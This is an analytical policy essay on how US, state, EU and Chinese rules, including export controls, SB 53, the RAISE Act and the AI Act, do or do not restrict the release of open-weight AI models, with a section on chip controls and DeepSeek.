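In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued an export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, the rule did not control weights that were freely available to the public. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that wrote the rule, judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for the time being.

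Under BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, a closed model also escaped control if it was less powerful than the best published one, so each strong open release would have exempted some closed models too. According to an article in the National Law Review, the rule could cover the remaining closed models even if their weights were produced abroad, as long as the data centre used chips under American export controls. The rule also told cloud companies to treat it as a red flag if they were helping certain foreign companies train a controlled model. Compute-governance researchers had proposed much the same role for cloud companies, but under this rule a developer could avoid the controls by publishing its weights.

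BIS gave companies 120 days to comply with most of the rule. Cheung and Wang (2026) write in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that the Trump administration rescinded it two days before that period ended and has not replaced it. They conclude that Washington has no legal tool for controlling model weights.

Export controls seem able to take a closed model out of use, but not one whose weights have been published. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, describes how the Commerce Department told Anthropic in June 2026 that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. A developer could not switch off copies of a model that people had already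 downloaded.

Under Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered based on classified tests of hacking ability rather than training compute. Developers may then volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process to create mandatory licensing.

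In August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the resulting framework covers only closed models. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials had told companies they were considering adding open-weight models, but Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted in October that the government had still not published the framework. An article at Tech Policy Press argues that the framework should include open-weight models, since a company ought to reduce foreseeable risks whether or not it publishes the weights.

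A mandatory American rule might also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections either way.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers open-weight models because its definition of deployment includes letting other people copy or modify a model. The law uses the 10^26 threshold and counts the developer's later fine-tuning towards it. Developers above the threshold must publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework.

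SB 53 does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model. It could still prevent a release if a large company had promised in its framework not to publish a model with certain abilities, because breaking that promise would be illegal. But the company writes the framework itself and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days.

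Both states came close to restricting the release of models. California's legislature passed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have forbidden developers to release a covered model if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. As *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains, SB 1047 would also have treated a covered model as a new one after fine-tuning with more than 3 × 10^25 operations. The governor vetoed the bill. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 contained a comparable ban, but later amendments removed it.

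### The European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closest to covering developers who publish weights, as the reply requires. It excuses developers of free and open-source models from some paperwork, such as technical documentation, but only if the model does not pose systemic risk. A developer could avoid the American export rule by publishing its weights, but not the EU's main safety duties.

The EU AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and offering a model for download counts as putting it on the market. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate such models. It can ask a developer to reduce a model's risks, restrict its availability or withdraw it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

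Developers do not need the Commission's permission to publish. To prevent a release, the Commission would have to intervene after the developer notifies it and before the developer uploads the weights. For a large training run, that interval could be several months, so the Act gives compute-based warning some legal force. A recall after publication would achieve much less, since people would keep their copies.

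The Commission also has a voluntary code of practice, whose signatories promise to release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Meta declined to sign in July 2025.

Some strong models fall below the Act's training-compute threshold, including, by Epoch AI's estimate, Kimi K2.5. The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk, but it would first have to notice it. Fines may also do little to deter a Chinese start-up with no business in Europe.

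| Rule | What triggers it | Could it stop an open release? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | No, reporting only | Revoked January 2025 |
| US export rule on weights | 10^26 operations, closed models only | No, published weights exempt | Rescinded May 2025 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Hacking ability | No, voluntary | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Only through the company's own framework | In force |
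| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Only through the company's own framework | Starts January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations, or designation | Yes, if the Commission intervenes in time | In force |

### Whether any developer has held back a release

There does not seem to be a documented case of a developer changing or withholding an open release because one of these safety duties required it. The lack of cases is weak evidence against the laws, since SB 53 is less than a year old and the Commission has had its powers for only four months.

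Two cases involving Meta come close to showing that rules can stop a developer from publishing weights. In 2024 Meta kept its multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, out of the EU because of what it called an unpredictable regulatory environment. However, its main complaint was about data protection, and people elsewhere could still download the weights. More recently, *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* quotes an assessment that a model, apparently Meta's, is "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form, having reached a "high risk" threshold before safeguards were applied. Meta appears to have been applying its own policy. SB 53 might now hold a company to such a policy, but it did not require Meta to rule out open release at that threshold.

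### Export controls and DeepSeek

The leading open-weight developers are Chinese, and the United States influences their training mainly through chips. It has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, some commentators took its low reported training costs as proof that the controls had failed.

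Heim and Huang argued in the newsletter ChinaTalk that it was too early to tell whether the export controls were working. DeepSeek had trained on H800s, which Nvidia designed to get around the 2022 rules, and these suited DeepSeek's work about as well as the H100s sold in America. Effective restrictions began only in October 2023, and Chinese companies still had the data centres they had built earlier. Heim and Huang expected the controls to hurt these companies more when they needed to upgrade or expand.

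Heim and Huang also thought DeepSeek's efficiency showed less than it seemed to. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s, but a company with far more chips could use the same methods to train a better model. DeepSeek had probably needed plenty of compute to discover those methods. It had built a cluster of 10,000 A100s and reportedly had 50,000 H800s. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, still said Chinese companies needed four times as much computing power for comparable results, and that chips were a bigger problem for DeepSeek than money.

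A shortage of chips also affects what happens after training. Heim and Huang estimate that AI companies spend 60 to 80 percent of their compute on deployment, which serves customers and produces training data for later models. Controls might therefore slow a whole industry even if they fail to stop any particular training run. Heim and Huang did not expect controls to stop capabilities from spreading, and they wanted governments to use the extra time to build defences.

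According to Cheung and Wang, Liang told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 percent of America's compute and was two years behind as a result. But the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months on most tests. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute, but argues that the companies adapt with better algorithms and more efficient ways of running models. Both sides seem to be partly right, since the controls have reduced China's compute by much more than the quality of its models.

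The government has kept closing gaps in the controls. Heim and Huang pointed out that DeepSeek could legally rent chips from foreign cloud companies. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on this kind of remote access, according to CNAS, the think tank where Scharre works.

Scharre's point that Chinese labs can download American open-weight models is a stronger argument that chip controls are futile than DeepSeek's training bill. The United States could discourage its own companies from publishing weights, but an article at Just Security argues that doing so alone would probably not slow China down and would send the rest of the world to Chinese models. Chip controls are still useful because they can delay the next model and limit how many copies a lab can run.

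Chip controls also do not stop a Chinese company from publishing the models it trains, and they may encourage it to do so. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, observes that Chinese start-ups struggle to serve their users and train new models with the chips they have. If they publish the weights, other people can run the models on their own hardware. Cheung and Wang add that outside developers then improve the models for free, and that Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to the models.

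American officials have considered other measures against Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) lists restrictions on trade with the developers and a possible order making American companies that host such models liable for security breaches. The Treasury secretary has said sanctions are "on the table", according to Lawfare. Most of these measures would reduce the use of Chinese models in America after their release. Sanctions might deter a developer from publishing, but only if it cared about American customers or suppliers.

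### China's own rules

The Chinese government could bind these developers directly. Webster has no doubt that it could stop them from publishing, and infers that officials did not find the risks of models like Kimi K3 unacceptable. Webster suggests that officials may feel able to wait because American companies will probably run into new dangers first, and China could then block upcoming Chinese releases. With a six-month lag, waiting is sensible if the danger becomes visible within six months.

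Several signs of a tiered system appeared in 2026. In May, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed three tiers at a meeting convened by a court within China's Supreme People's Court. Developers would only file paperwork for basic open-source technology, would undergo a security assessment for frontier technology, and in principle would not publish the most sensitive technology. In July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had discussed limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai.

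In *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), published on 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export control list and invited comments until 15 November. They also ordered companies to register before exporting any of these technologies, starting immediately. Licensing a technology for use abroad counts as an export. Companies must name the recipient and destination country on the registration form, which does not suit a file that anyone can download. Technology that is already public is exempt.

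According to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), China's draft rules restrict exports of AI models with more than two trillion weights. Kimi K3 exceeds that threshold, while GLM-5.3 is far below it despite its hacking ability. The number of weights is an even cruder measure of risk than training compute.

For now the draft is lenient towards open releases. In ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the commerce ministry described it as a tiered approach and said open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences, granted more or less on filing. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases by 22 October.

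Still, this duty applies to some of the leading open-weight developers before they publish, which no American rule does. The Chinese government could make it much stricter by ending automatic approval for some models. The draft would also ban exports of AI-driven technology for generating malicious code, and officials might one day decide that the ban covers a general-purpose model with strong hacking skills. But these are export controls, and China may use them to protect its own security and industry without doing much about misuse elsewhere.

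### The case for leaving weights open

Many companies oppose limits on release because they would lose the benefits of open weights. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter dated 24 July, has more than 230 signatories, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI. The letter argues that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without paying to train their own. It adds that customers can keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier, and that outside researchers can look for flaws. The signatories also worry that a few closed models would become single points of failure. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance made a similar plea in December, citing lower costs across the economy.

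The benefits the letter describes are real, although some signatories sell chips or cloud services that people use to run open models. Most of these benefits would remain under a rule that held back only the few models that failed a serious safety test. The letter recommends using smaller, specialised models for everyday work and saving the most capable ones for the hardest problems. Its cybersecurity argument is harder to reconcile with such a rule, because defenders may need models as good as the attackers' and the rule would deny them some of those models.

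The letter asks governments to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms". This is reasonable for a hosted model, but with an open-weight model, the harm might be demonstrated only after millions of people have the weights. The letter does not oppose compute policy in general, and it asks the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power.

Another position is that weights should stay open and governments should regulate hardware instead. The rescinded export rule was the closest official policy to this, because it controlled chips and closed weights but not published weights. Gomes also relies heavily on safeguards built into chips. Someone who holds this view can accept most of compute governance, including export controls and reports of large training runs, and reject only its use to restrict publication.

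This makes sense if the main worry is a hostile state or a large criminal operation, because both need many chips. Heim and Huang likewise expect limits on compute to hinder mass surveillance much more than they hinder anything a single user does. It makes less sense if the main worry is one person with a single copy of the weights, because governments could reach that person through hardware only by monitoring small numbers of chips.
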